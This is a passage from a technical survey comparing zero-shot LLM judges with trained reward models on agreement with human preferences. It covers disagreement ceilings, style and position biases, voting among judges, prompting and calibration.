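Suppose that a share p of people prefer the first of two responses, and that the label records the choice of one person picked at random. A model that chooses the first response matches the label with probability p, and a model that chooses the second matches it with probability 1 − p. Let s be +1 when the model picks the response that most people prefer and −1 when it picks the other one. Both cases then fit one expression:

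probability of a match = 1/2 + s × |p − 1/2|

Averaging over all the pairs, which the symbol E denotes, gives the agreement:

agreement = 1/2 + E[s × |p − 1/2|]

A model does best when it sides with the majority on every pair. In that case s is always +1, which gives the human ceiling, 1/2 + E|p − 1/2|.

Suppose people split 80/20 on half of a test's pairs and 55/45 on the other half. The best possible score is 67.5%, the average of 80% and 55%. A judge that picks the majority's choice on 90% of the clear pairs and 50% of the close ones matches 74% of the labels on the clear pairs (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20) and 50% on the close ones. Its overall score is 62%, only 5.5 points below the best possible.

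The gap between a reward model and a judge shrinks in the same way. On pairs with a given split, the gap is 2 × |p − 1/2| times the difference in how often the two models pick the majority's choice. The table shows the gap when the reward model picks the majority's choice 20 percentage points more often than the judge.

| How people split | Multiplier | Gap in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 0.9 | 18 |
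| 80/20 | 0.6 | 12 |
| 65/35 | 0.3 | 6 |
| 55/45 | 0.1 | 2 |

A small gap can therefore mean that the judge predicts people well, or that people disagree so much that predicting the majority hardly pays.

The ceiling is usually higher than the rate at which people agree with each other. Two people picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which averages 59% in the example, while the ceiling is 67.5%. This is why GPT-4 could agree with experts in the 2023 study more often than they agreed with each other, without being a better judge. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) checked a GPT-5-nano judge on 60 questions from each of two Reddit forums. It agreed with annotators 62% to 80% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 69% to 77% of the time. Such a judge may still have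 room to improve. If two people agree 73% of the time, the ceiling could be as low as 73%, if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, or as high as 84%, if the split is the same on every pair.

Estimating the ceiling from a few labels per pair makes it look too high. When three people judge a pair on which opinion is evenly divided, at least two of them must agree, and the larger side gets 75% of the votes on average. The estimated ceiling would then be 75% when the true one is 50%. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses this kind of error for emotion labels. The ceiling also depends on which label is used. In the earlier example, using the majority of three votes as the label would raise the ceiling from 67.5% to about 73.5%.

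Disagreement is common in real preference data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets with several annotators per pair. Even when pairs with only slight preferences are left out, annotators disagreed about the better response on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and found that the level of detail was a cause of disagreement in 38% to 44% of them, while errors in the responses were a cause in only 14% to 24%. So most of the disagreement doesn't come from careless annotation.

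*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 labels for each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended requests. When GPT-4o judged overall quality, its scores had a correlation of 0.24 with people's preferences on all the pairs and 0.03 on the 65% of pairs where people disagreed most. For a Tulu reward model, the best of six in the test, the correlation fell from 0.40 to 0.17. Some of the drop for each model is automatic, because people's average preferences vary less on pairs that divide them. But both drops fit the formula's prediction that both kinds of model do worse where people disagree.

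### The judge does not know whose preferences to predict

The share p depends on who is choosing. Forum readers may prefer a story that editors would reject, and a general-purpose judge usually receives no information about which group supplied the labels.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this information matters. Each of its 2,830 questions comes with about five criteria for what the person asking wanted. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met the criteria and one that avoided them. Human annotators rated both kinds well for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but on the personal criteria they gave the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

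Gemini 3 Flash, the best judge without the criteria, picked the right response in 72% to 76% of cases, depending on the subject. When it was given the criteria and some of the user's earlier questions, it was right 98% to 99% of the time, so it could compare the responses well enough once it had that information.

The contrast would probably be smaller with real users, because the labels follow from how Gemini wrote the responses rather than from users' choices. The second task was therefore mostly to recognise whether a text followed a list of instructions. The rejected responses were also somewhat less helpful in general (4.3 to 4.6, compared with 4.9 to 5.0), which may have helped the judge when it had no criteria.

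Training on other people's choices did not supply the missing information. Ma and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on votes from Chatbot Arena. One built on an eight-billion-parameter Llama scored 58% to 61%, and one built on a three-billion-parameter Llama scored 69% to 71%. The best published reward model that gives each response a number scored 66% to 75%. All three scored below the untrained Gemini in every subject.

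*RMGAP* puts the preference into the request. For each task, language models wrote four responses in different styles, then four versions of the request, each calling for one of those styles. For example, one version asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation suited to teenagers at a community workshop. Skywork-Reward-V2, a trained reward model with eight billion parameters, picked the intended response in 70.0% of pairs. Qwen3-235B, a much larger untrained judge, scored 69.8%, so the gap between trained and untrained judges almost disappeared.

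Model size and scoring method both mattered. Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.2% when it ranked all four responses at once, but 66.8% when the researchers used the probabilities it gave to its verdicts. Across three wordings of the same request, the large judge kept the same ranking of the four responses in 16% of cases, compared with 58% for the reward model. As in Ma and colleagues' test, language models produced the labels, so *RMGAP* measures whether a model can follow a stated preference, not how well it predicts real people's preferences.

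A judge can also notice the same qualities as people but weigh them differently. In *DSArena*, users compare two AI-written analyses of their own data. Three untrained judges each agreed with 66% to 67% of 500 votes. Users chose the analysis with more figures 69.7% of the time, compared with an average of 56.7% for the judges. The judges were more likely than users to choose the analysis in which the AI had used software tools more (67.9% versus 60.6%).

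The difference was sharper on 37 pairs where the judges agreed that one report had better charts and the other was more correct. The judges chose the more correct report 68% to 78% of the time, while users chose it only 40.5% of the time. The judges' preference is unsurprising, because they had themselves decided which report was more correct. These pairs also explain little of the overall disagreement, because they are only 7% of the sample. If users' and judges' choices on these pairs were unrelated, a judge that chose the more correct report 78% of the time would match about 45% of the users' votes on them, and one that always chose the report with better charts would match 59.5%. Switching from the first policy to the second would raise overall agreement by about one point.

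*DSArena* proposes training a reward model on these votes. Such a model could learn to give charts more weight, and it would then agree with users more often without being any better at recognising sound statistics.

Training on ordinary labels therefore fixes this problem only for people like those who supplied the labels. Suppose two groups each split 80/20 on every pair, but their majorities agree on only 70% of the pairs. A model that always predicted the first group's majority choice would match 80% of that group's labels and 62% of the second group's. This could help explain why the LitBench model did so much worse on other researchers' labels than on Reddit votes.

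### Biases toward length, style and a judge's own writing

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured five biases with pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote a response to make it longer, more like a list, more full of jargon, more flattering or vaguer. It then rewrote the result to remove that feature, so that both versions in the pair were the model's rewrites. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature. The researchers compared the majority choice with the choices of three untrained judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and four reward models trained on Skywork's preference data.

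The judges chose the flattering response about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The judges also differed widely from people on length and vagueness. The reward models came closer to people's overall preference for flattery, but they disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. Across all five features, they disagreed with the majority 39.4% of the time. Disagreement was lowest for lists, at about 15%, because people liked them too.

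The training labels probably account for some of this. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training pairs. Annotators had chosen the response with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. A slight preference in the labels seems to have become much stronger in the reward models. Jargon may often appear in responses that are better for other reasons, and the labels don't directly identify which feature the annotator liked.

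To separate the five features, the researchers added training pairs in which the original winner beat a version of the loser with more of one feature, such as jargon or padding. Training on these pairs reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the new pairs penalised both features, which the reward models had not favoured more than people did. Labels can therefore reduce a style bias if the pairs isolate it, but ordinary preference labels can create or preserve one. Chat users vote for the longer response more often than not, so training on their votes won't remove a bias toward length.

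Judges may also favour their own writing. Because a judge might pick its own responses often simply because they are better, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured bias as the win rate a judge gave its own responses minus the win rate three other strong models gave them. On 500 requests, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters overrated its own responses by 41.7 points, while the version with 14 billion parameters did so by only 2.1. Much of the bias seems to come from style. When another model rewrote all the responses in one lively style, the bias of an eight-billion-parameter Llama fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

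This measure could miss preferences the judge shares with the three reference models, whose combined verdict matched human annotators on 74% of 100 pairs. Still, an excess of about two points is too small to explain most of the larger gaps. Self-preference also matters only when the test includes the judge's own writing or something like it, so it can't explain why judges trailed on LitBench, where people wrote all the stories.

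### Sometimes the judge cannot tell which answer is right

When people can check which answer is correct, nearly all of them will probably prefer it. The multiplier in the table is then close to 1, so a judge's errors on these pairs lower its agreement with people almost one for one. The drop is smaller when users can't check the answer or care more about something else.

Capable judges now make few errors of this kind on standard tests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges on 1,000 pairs from *RewardBench*, and the best was right 95.5% of the time. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tests whether small models can recognise correct answers, the best judge reached 89.55%. Missing knowledge still matters on harder material, since adding a reference answer improved results in the study of Chinese law.

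Preference labels are a poor way to supply such knowledge. A label records which of two answers to a legal question is better, but not the relevant law, and a model can learn to predict the label from some other difference between the answers. This may be why the Llama reward model trained on UltraInteract did so badly on unfamiliar reasoning problems. In the experiments for *RewardBench 2*, too, accuracy on mathematics depended much more on the base model than on the preference data.

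But training can help a judge use knowledge it already has. The same Llama model improved on those unfamiliar problems when the researchers trained it with STaR-DPO. It can't have improved by learning the raters' habits, because the labels on both sets of problems marked which answers were correct.

### Why a vote among judges recovers little

If judges made mistakes independently, a majority vote would correct most of them. Kohli compared the majority vote of nine judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from seven model families with the best single judge. The last column shows the vote's estimated accuracy if judges with the same individual error rates had erred independently.

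| Test | Best judge | Vote of nine | Vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8 | 72.0 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 84.2 | 77.7 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2 | 88.7 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 95.5 | 92.7 | 99.5 |

The first three tests concern what follows from a short text or what best explains it, and the correct label is the majority choice of 100 people. Only *RewardBench* compares responses to a prompt.

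A formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the judges are together worth k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges. On *RewardBench* φ was 0.44, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 / 0.44, or about 2.3.

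Judges from different companies still made correlated errors, and the most strongly correlated pair on MNLI was Claude and Gemini. Asking the judges to reason first raised the average correlation on MNLI from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the accuracy of the panel's vote from 72.0% to 69.2%. The judges also shared errors on questions that weren't ambiguous. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

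The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, and their combined vote scored 4.5 points higher. Finding the best judge requires labels, so a developer who has none may reasonably prefer a panel.

Other studies also found that combining models' votes works little or no better than using the best single model. The best jury of three in *SLMJury* scored 89.61%, 0.06 points above the best single judge, and a vote of eight judges gained nothing over the best one on marked advertisements in *LLMAdBench*. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language-model judges repeated another model's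 wrong verdicts on 92 health benchmark items 55.8% of the time, about twice the baseline rate of 27.5%.

Training is better suited than voting to correcting errors that judges share, because a mistake that always goes in the same direction leaves a pattern in the labels. If judges regularly undervalue charts, a model trained on users' votes can learn to value them more. That correction helps only with people who share those users' taste, whereas correcting a mistake about the law should help with any group of people. Reward models trained on the same labels may also share new errors, as the four Skywork-trained models did when they overvalued jargon.

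### Has the trained model only learned quirks of its dataset?

Part of a reward model's lead may come from learning quirks of the dataset rather than learning more about what people prefer. Its training and test data often share raters, kinds of response and filtering rules, so it can benefit from patterns that an untrained judge has had no chance to learn. The LitBench model's weak results outside Reddit support this explanation.

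The main reply is that raters' habits are also preferences. Reddit voters tended to vote against first-person stories, and a model that predicts their votes ought to account for this. The same can be true of length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier work in which Bu and colleagues tried two ways of making a reward model less sensitive to length. Both lowered its overall agreement with preference labels and more than doubled its failures on prompts where annotators wanted the longer response. Some of the apparent length bias therefore reflected what those annotators wanted.

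This reply doesn't cover quirks of how a dataset was built. In UltraInteract, for example, correct responses may be marked by the stronger model's style. LitBench, though, balanced length, and a model trained on older stories still predicted votes on newer ones.

*TIGER*, the study of research ideas, provides more direct evidence that some learned preferences extend beyond one rater. Reward models trained on either researcher's ratings predicted the other's almost as well. The small difference may reflect personal habits, but with only two researchers, it is hard to tell how widely others would share the preferences they have in common.

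## How much of the gap can a better prompt close?

A better prompt can close or even reverse the gap when the labels mark correct answers, but it usually changes agreement by only a few points when they record people's taste. The clearest evidence comes from Frick and colleagues, who ran the same judges on the same pairs under two prompts.

The prompts come from two automatic chatbot benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. According to *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025), AlpacaEval's prompt asks only for the letter of the better response, while Arena-Hard's has the judge first answer the user's question itself, then give a verdict on a scale that includes "much better", "better" and a tie. Each cell in the table gives agreement under AlpacaEval's prompt first, then under Arena-Hard's.

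| Test (% agreement) | Claude 3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 63 → 86 | 64 → 81 | 66 → 73 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 66 → 81 | 57 → 71 | 66 → 73 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56 → 63 | 53 → 57 | 56 → 56 |
| MBPP-Plus (code) | 52 → 54 | 52 → 54 | 52 → 58 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 57 → 58 | 56 → 56 | 56 → 56 |
| Users' votes, mathematics | 66.7 → 71.8 | 63.7 → 70.2 | 65.1 → 68.9 |
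| Users' votes, easy prompts | 67.0 → 67.0 | 65.4 → 67.5 | 67.4 → 64.1 |
| Users' votes, all | 65.3 → 67.3 | 62.8 → 66.5 | 65.3 → 64.3 |

A judge that has solved a mathematics problem can check each response against its own answer. When comparing code, writing its own program is less useful, because that doesn't show which of the two other programs has a bug. On a matter of taste, the judge's own answer is another opinion, and it may bias the judge towards responses that resemble it.

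Six judges were tested with both prompts against the users' votes. Arena-Hard's prompt raised agreement on mathematics for all six, by about 4 points on average. Across all votes, it raised agreement for three judges and lowered it for the other three, with an average gain of half a point. On easy user prompts, it lowered agreement by about a point. The two judge prompts also differ in wording and in the form of the verdict, so having the judge write its own answer may not account for the whole effect.

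The prompt can determine whether a zero-shot judge or a trained reward model appears better. The reward model Athene-RM-70B scored 79% on the MATH pairs. It beat Claude by 16 points when Claude used AlpacaEval's prompt, but trailed by 7 when Claude used Arena-Hard's. On users' mathematics votes, no judge using AlpacaEval's prompt beat Athene. The judges' lead on mathematics therefore depends on a prompt, like Arena-Hard's, that makes them work through the problem.

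A prompt can help by making the judge do more computation, as Arena-Hard's does. Reasoning and repeated verdicts both add computation. A prompt can also give the judge information about the labels, through criteria, rubrics, descriptions of the raters or labelled examples.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested small Qwen3 judges. These models can answer directly or use a "thinking" mode, in which they write out their reasoning first. The researchers showed each *RewardBench* pair in both orders and compared thinking with several additions to the prompt. These are the results for the four-billion-parameter model:

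| Method | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| Several verdicts combined | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 3.0 |
| Seven labelled examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| Reference answer from Claude | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.4 |
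| Thinking | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8 |

Thinking added 10.5 points on average, almost all of it on harder chat and reasoning tasks, where one response is better for a reason the judge can check. It also made the judge less sensitive to the order of the responses, raising its consistency under swapping from 83% to 91%.

On safety, the rubric helped more than thinking did, presumably because a judge can't work out a refusal policy by thinking harder. But the judge must also be able to apply the policy. With the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters), the rubric lowered agreement on safety from 47.8% to 44.0%.

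These gains partly reflect how Qwen3's developers trained it to reason. Simply asking another model to reason can lower agreement. In *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025), an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fell from 72.0% to 70.2% agreement on *RewardBench* when it wrote a chain of thought first, and from 58.6% to 51.2% on harder chat.

Reasoning is also less useful for predicting votes on everyday chat. When Salinas and colleagues tested open models on such votes, asking the judge for an explanation or for its own answer lowered agreement. This fits the earlier results on creative writing, where reasoning made little difference to zero-shot judges.

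### Repeated scores and stated criteria

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested both kinds of help on *RewardBench 2*. Their main judge, GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, scored four responses separately, each from 1 to 10. A judgment counted as right only if the correct response scored higher than the other three.

| Method | Correct (%) | Ties (%) |
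|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt, one score | 71.7 | 20.4 |
| One-sentence criterion added | 74.7 | 17.4 |
| Average of eight scores | 81.5 | 4.5 |
| Both | 83.6 | 3.2 |

The standard prompt lists only general qualities, such as helpfulness and depth. The added sentence states what matters most for the category. For mathematics, that is whether the reasoning is valid and the final answer accurate. Adding these sentences raised agreement on mathematics by 12 points and on safety by 3.3, while the changes in the other three categories were within sampling error. The researchers did not fit the sentences to the test, because they wrote them before collecting any data.

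Averaging repeated scores looks much more effective, but part of the gain comes from breaking ties. Suppose every tie was between the correct response and one other, and a coin toss decided it. The standard prompt would then score 71.7 + 20.4/2 = 81.9%, and the average of eight scores would reach 81.5 + 4.5/2 = 83.8%. The gain would be about 2 points instead of 9.8. The true gain is probably between these figures, because some ties will have involved only wrong responses. A judge that must choose between two responses has fewer ties to break, so it should gain less from repetition. In the Qwen3 experiment, combining several verdicts added less than a point.

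More detailed criteria don't always help. In *SESSE*, Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef (2026) used a language model to turn a judge's errors on 1,985 labelled pairs into criteria, written as questions such as which response better satisfies a given property. The judge then voted on the questions relevant to each new pair. On 1,000 other *RewardBench* pairs, excluding those where the votes tied, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 93.3% of the time with this method and 94.5% with ordinary chain-of-thought. The weaker Gemini Flash Lite was right 82.0% of the time with this method and 88.0% with chain-of-thought.

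Even for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose overall agreement changed little, agreement changed more on some types of request. The criteria raised agreement from 75.9% to 91.5% on requests that a chatbot should refuse. But agreement fell by about a quarter on harmless requests that sound dangerous, because the method used safety criteria where they didn't apply.

### Telling the judge what the labellers wanted

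A rubric can help a great deal when experts use a standard that the judge wouldn't apply by default. For *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), finance professionals wrote rubrics for judging financial models built in spreadsheets. Each rubric has 5 to 11 categories and up to 140 scoring criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.6's grades had a correlation of 0.63 with human grades when it used the rubrics, compared with 0.20 when it used a short general guide written by someone without financial expertise.

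The human graders had used the same rubric, so including it in the prompt gave the judge the rules behind the labels, much as the reference answers did in the study of Chinese law. The comparison also covers only ten tasks and measures scores rather than preferences between pairs. Even with the rubric, the judge rated the AI-built spreadsheets higher than people did.

A judge's leniency matters less when it compares two responses. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that detailed prompts lowered judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points on a classification task, while design choices rarely affected accuracy. If a prompt makes a judge equally stricter towards both responses in a pair, its preference stays the same. A prompt may therefore change a judge's scores without improving its agreement with human preferences on pairs.

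Information about an individual can also help if it is specific enough. In the personalised benchmark by Ma and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B received each user's personal criteria and preferred the same response as human raters on 97.5% of the pairs, though the raters were applying the same criteria. The judge scored the two responses equally on almost all the other pairs, and it contradicted the raters on only nine of 2,830.

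A general profile of someone is much weaker evidence of what they will prefer. *APM* (2026) asked gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to rate how well responses suited a particular user. The model tended to reward general quality instead, and giving it a profile of the user reduced this tendency but did not remove it.

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether several kinds of information in the prompt help a judge predict real people's choices. The data come from Chatbot Arena and from PRISM, a collection of conversations with people around the world, in which many of the conversations are about values and controversial subjects. The researchers kept pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed strongly, so an ordinary judge starts close to chance.

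Their method builds a prompt from a few of a user's earlier choices:

1. The judge guesses which response the user preferred and explains why, and the method keeps explanations that led to the right choice.
2. A language model turns those explanations into a short description of the user.
3. The method selects the earlier choices that best help the judge predict others that it has set aside for checking.

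For Llama-3.3-70B, adding demographic details to the prompt made no clear difference to agreement on PRISM (53.9%, against 54.4% with the plain prompt), while the user's earlier choices raised it to 57.8%. On Chatbot Arena, earlier choices raised agreement from 56.7% to 62.0%, while a written description alone gave 53.7%. Adding the description to the choices did not raise agreement further. The Chatbot Arena scores have a margin of error of about 4 points, so the PRISM result is more reliable. Descriptions did help a smaller Llama model, although they don't record what a particular person preferred, as earlier choices do.

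### Labelled examples in the prompt

A judge given labelled examples is no longer zero-shot, and the examples don't always help. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* reports that on *RewardBench*, eight examples raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's agreement from 72.0% to 74.6% but lowered LLaVA-OneVision-7B's from 57.9% to 50.7%. LLaVA's agreement on ordinary chat fell from 82.9% to 43.4%, so the longer prompt seems to have disrupted a comparison the model could already make.

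Examples can also help for reasons unrelated to human preferences. Lail and Markham showed their judge one scored response. An example from an unrelated category helped as much as one from the matching category, which suggests that the example mainly showed the judge how to use the scale. Once the judge averaged eight scores, the example made almost no difference.

A judge may also gain little from labeled examples in its prompt. In another test from the activation study, the wrong response was much longer than the correct one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B picked the correct response only 1.4% of the time without examples and 8.7% with eight.

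The researchers then used labelled examples in a different way. They recorded the average activity that 80 examples produced in some of the model's attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text. When the model judged a new pair, they inserted those averages into the same heads. Agreement rose to 78.4%. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged but uses labels to choose the heads, so it lies between prompting and training. It used ten times as many examples as the prompt, but the model could clearly learn to resist length bias much better than it did when prompted.

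### Choosing a prompt is a weak form of training

Developers can also use labels without putting any in the prompt, by trying many prompts and keeping the one that agrees with people most often. Salinas and colleagues searched 4,480 configurations of open models, made from 80 prompts and 56 combinations of model and settings. They tested all of them on a ninth of the labelled pairs, the best third on a third of the pairs, and the best ninth on the full set. If there are N configurations and P pairs, the number of verdicts is

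N × P/9 + N/3 × P/3 + N/9 × P = NP/3

This is a third of what a full search would need. The search found configurations that beat earlier judges, but it used human labels to choose them.

Other methods rewrite the prompt itself. In *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, takes up to ten of the judge's mistakes at a time and writes a new prompt for judging images. This method matched or beat three earlier prompt-search methods.

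Choosing a prompt transfers far less information from the labels than training does. Picking one of 80 prompts transfers at most log₂ 80, or about 6.3 bits, and picking one of 4,480 configurations at most about 12.1 bits, while training a reward model can adjust billions of weights. A prompt search can show that a judge should emphasize accuracy more, but it can't capture thousands of small regularities in people's choices unless someone writes them into the prompt.

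Searching for a better prompt can still overfit to the test pairs. With 500 pairs and 70% agreement, each prompt's score has a standard error of about 2 points. If six prompts were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would overstate that prompt's true agreement by about 2.6 points on average. In practice the overestimate is smaller because the prompts are tested on the same pairs, but a fair comparison still needs new pairs.

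If the trained reward model stays the same, a gap measured with one prompt is an upper bound on the gap with the best prompt:

gap with best prompt = reward model's agreement − judge's highest agreement ≤ gap with any one prompt

The bound doesn't cover improvements to the reward model, which might also gain from better training data or, if it is generative, a better prompt.

### What remained after the prompts improved

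The table compares gaps before and after the prompting change that helped a given judge most. The *RewardBench 2* row combines Lail and Markham's results with the published scores of Skywork-Reward-V2, which average about 89% across the five categories Lail and Markham used, weighted by category size.

| Test and judge | Trained reward model | Gap, plain prompt | Gap, improved prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
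| MATH, Claude 3.5 | Athene-RM-70B | 16 | −7 |
| *RewardBench 2*, GPT-5.4 | Skywork-Reward-V2 | 17 | 6 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B | Same model, trained | 21 | 6 |
| *RewardBench*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Same model, trained on 130 examples | 1.6 | −1.0 |
| Users' votes, Claude 3.5 | Athene-RM-70B | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| PRISM, Llama-3.1-8B | VPL | 5.4 | 3.0 |

The improvements came from different methods. Reasoning closed most of the gap on UltraFeedback. On *RewardBench 2*, the judge was given a criterion and scored each response eight times. The criterion alone would have left a gap of about 14 points, and some of the further improvement came from breaking ties. The result for Qwen2.5-VL-7B depends on labelled examples in the prompt and on a reward model trained on very little data.

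Only the last two rows use people's preferences as labels. On users' votes, the gap was small to begin with. On PRISM, the improved prompt closed a little under half of the gap. It still trailed Variational Preference Learning (VPL) by 3 points, although both had the same kind of information about each user. VPL is a reward model that learns a compact representation of each user from a few choices, and it was the best of three such methods with this Llama model. On Chatbot Arena, however, Ryan and colleagues found that the prompt beat all three methods by at least 4.9 points. Ordinary Bradley-Terry models fine-tuned on the benchmark's data beat every prompt on both datasets.

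LitBench's 5-point gap also remained after its researchers had chosen the best of six prompts, some of which named Reddit users as the audience.

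## What can calibration repair, and what can it not?

Calibration adjusts the judge's output without changing the judge or its prompt. Correcting for position bias or tied scores can raise agreement with humans, sometimes by more than 10 points for a weak judge, because both problems hide the judge's existing preferences. Rescaling the judge's confidence makes its probabilities more accurate but never changes which response it picks, so rescaling can't close any of the gap in agreement.

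### How a verdict becomes a probability

The most direct way to get a probability from a judge is to use its answer tokens. If the model gives A a probability of 0.45 as the next token and B 0.15, the probability that A is better is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. Researchers can also run the judge repeatedly and count its verdicts, so 24 out of 32 for A would again give 75%. Or they can ask it to state its confidence as a number.

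*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that a single score from a Bradley-Terry model is not a probability. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) put single scores from Skywork-Reward-V2 through the sigmoid and got a probability of 90% where the true rate of correct answers was 47%.

Calibration error measures how far a model's probabilities are from its actual success rate. Researchers group the verdicts by probability, find the difference between the probability and the share of correct verdicts in each group, and average the differences. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower values are better on both measures.

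Suppose a judge is 90% confident on ten pairs and gets seven right, and is 60% confident on ten others and gets six right:

- calibration error = 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.7| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.10
- Brier score = (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9² + 6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 20 = 0.245

If the judge had been 70% confident on the first ten pairs, its calibration error would be zero and its Brier score 0.225, but it would still have got 13 of the 20 pairs right. A judge that was 65% confident on every pair would also have a calibration error of zero, but its confidence would not help to tell easy pairs from hard ones. Its Brier score would be slightly worse, at 0.228.

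If 65% of people prefer a response, a well-calibrated judge gives it a 65% chance of being preferred. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) therefore trains judges to match the distribution of people's preferences instead of a single correct answer. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) defines calibration relative to a target population, so a judge's probabilities could be accurate for Reddit voters but not for editors.

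### Removing position bias

The log-odds of a probability p are log[p / (1 − p)], and the sigmoid turns them back into p. Let d be the judge's preference for response X over response Y on quality, and b its bias toward whichever response comes first. The judge sees the pair in both orders:

- X first: log-odds for X = d + b
- Y first: log-odds for Y = −d + b

Half the difference between them is [(d + b) − (−d + b)] / 2 = d, so the bias cancels out.

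With d = 0.4 and b = 0.8, the judge gives X a 77% probability of being better when X comes first, and gives Y 60% when Y comes first. It picks the first response both times, so a researcher who sees only the verdicts would record a tie. The corrected log-odds are 0.4, which gives X a 60% probability.

Averaging the two probabilities for X, 77% and 40%, gives 58%. The average always picks the same winner as the corrected log-odds, but a strong bias pulls it toward 50%. If b were 2.35, it would be only 53%. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates b separately for each judge before comparing judges' preferences.

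In this model, the judge picks the same position in both orders whenever its preference is weaker than its bias. With b = 0.8, this happens on every pair where its confidence without the bias would be below 69%. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimated the bias of three judges on summaries at −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where negative values favor the second response. If these estimates are in log-odds, Haiku would pick the same position in both orders whenever its confidence without the bias was below about 91%.

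A strongly biased judge can also contradict itself and be confident in both verdicts. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) describes this behaviour in judges that compared search results.

The gain from the correction depends on how many verdicts contradict each other. Let f be the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same position in both orders, and a the share of those pairs on which its underlying preference matches the label. If each contradiction counts as half right, then

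gain in agreement = f × (a − 1/2)

For DeepSeek-V4-Flash on WritingPreferenceBench, f was 62%. If its underlying preference matched the experts' on 60% of those pairs, the correction would add about 6 points. *BayesJudge* found almost no position bias in this model on summaries. Either its bias varies by task, or its preference between the creative texts was so weak that even a small bias decided the verdict.

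In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges had to choose between summaries presented in both orders. The share of contradictory verdicts ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120B to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

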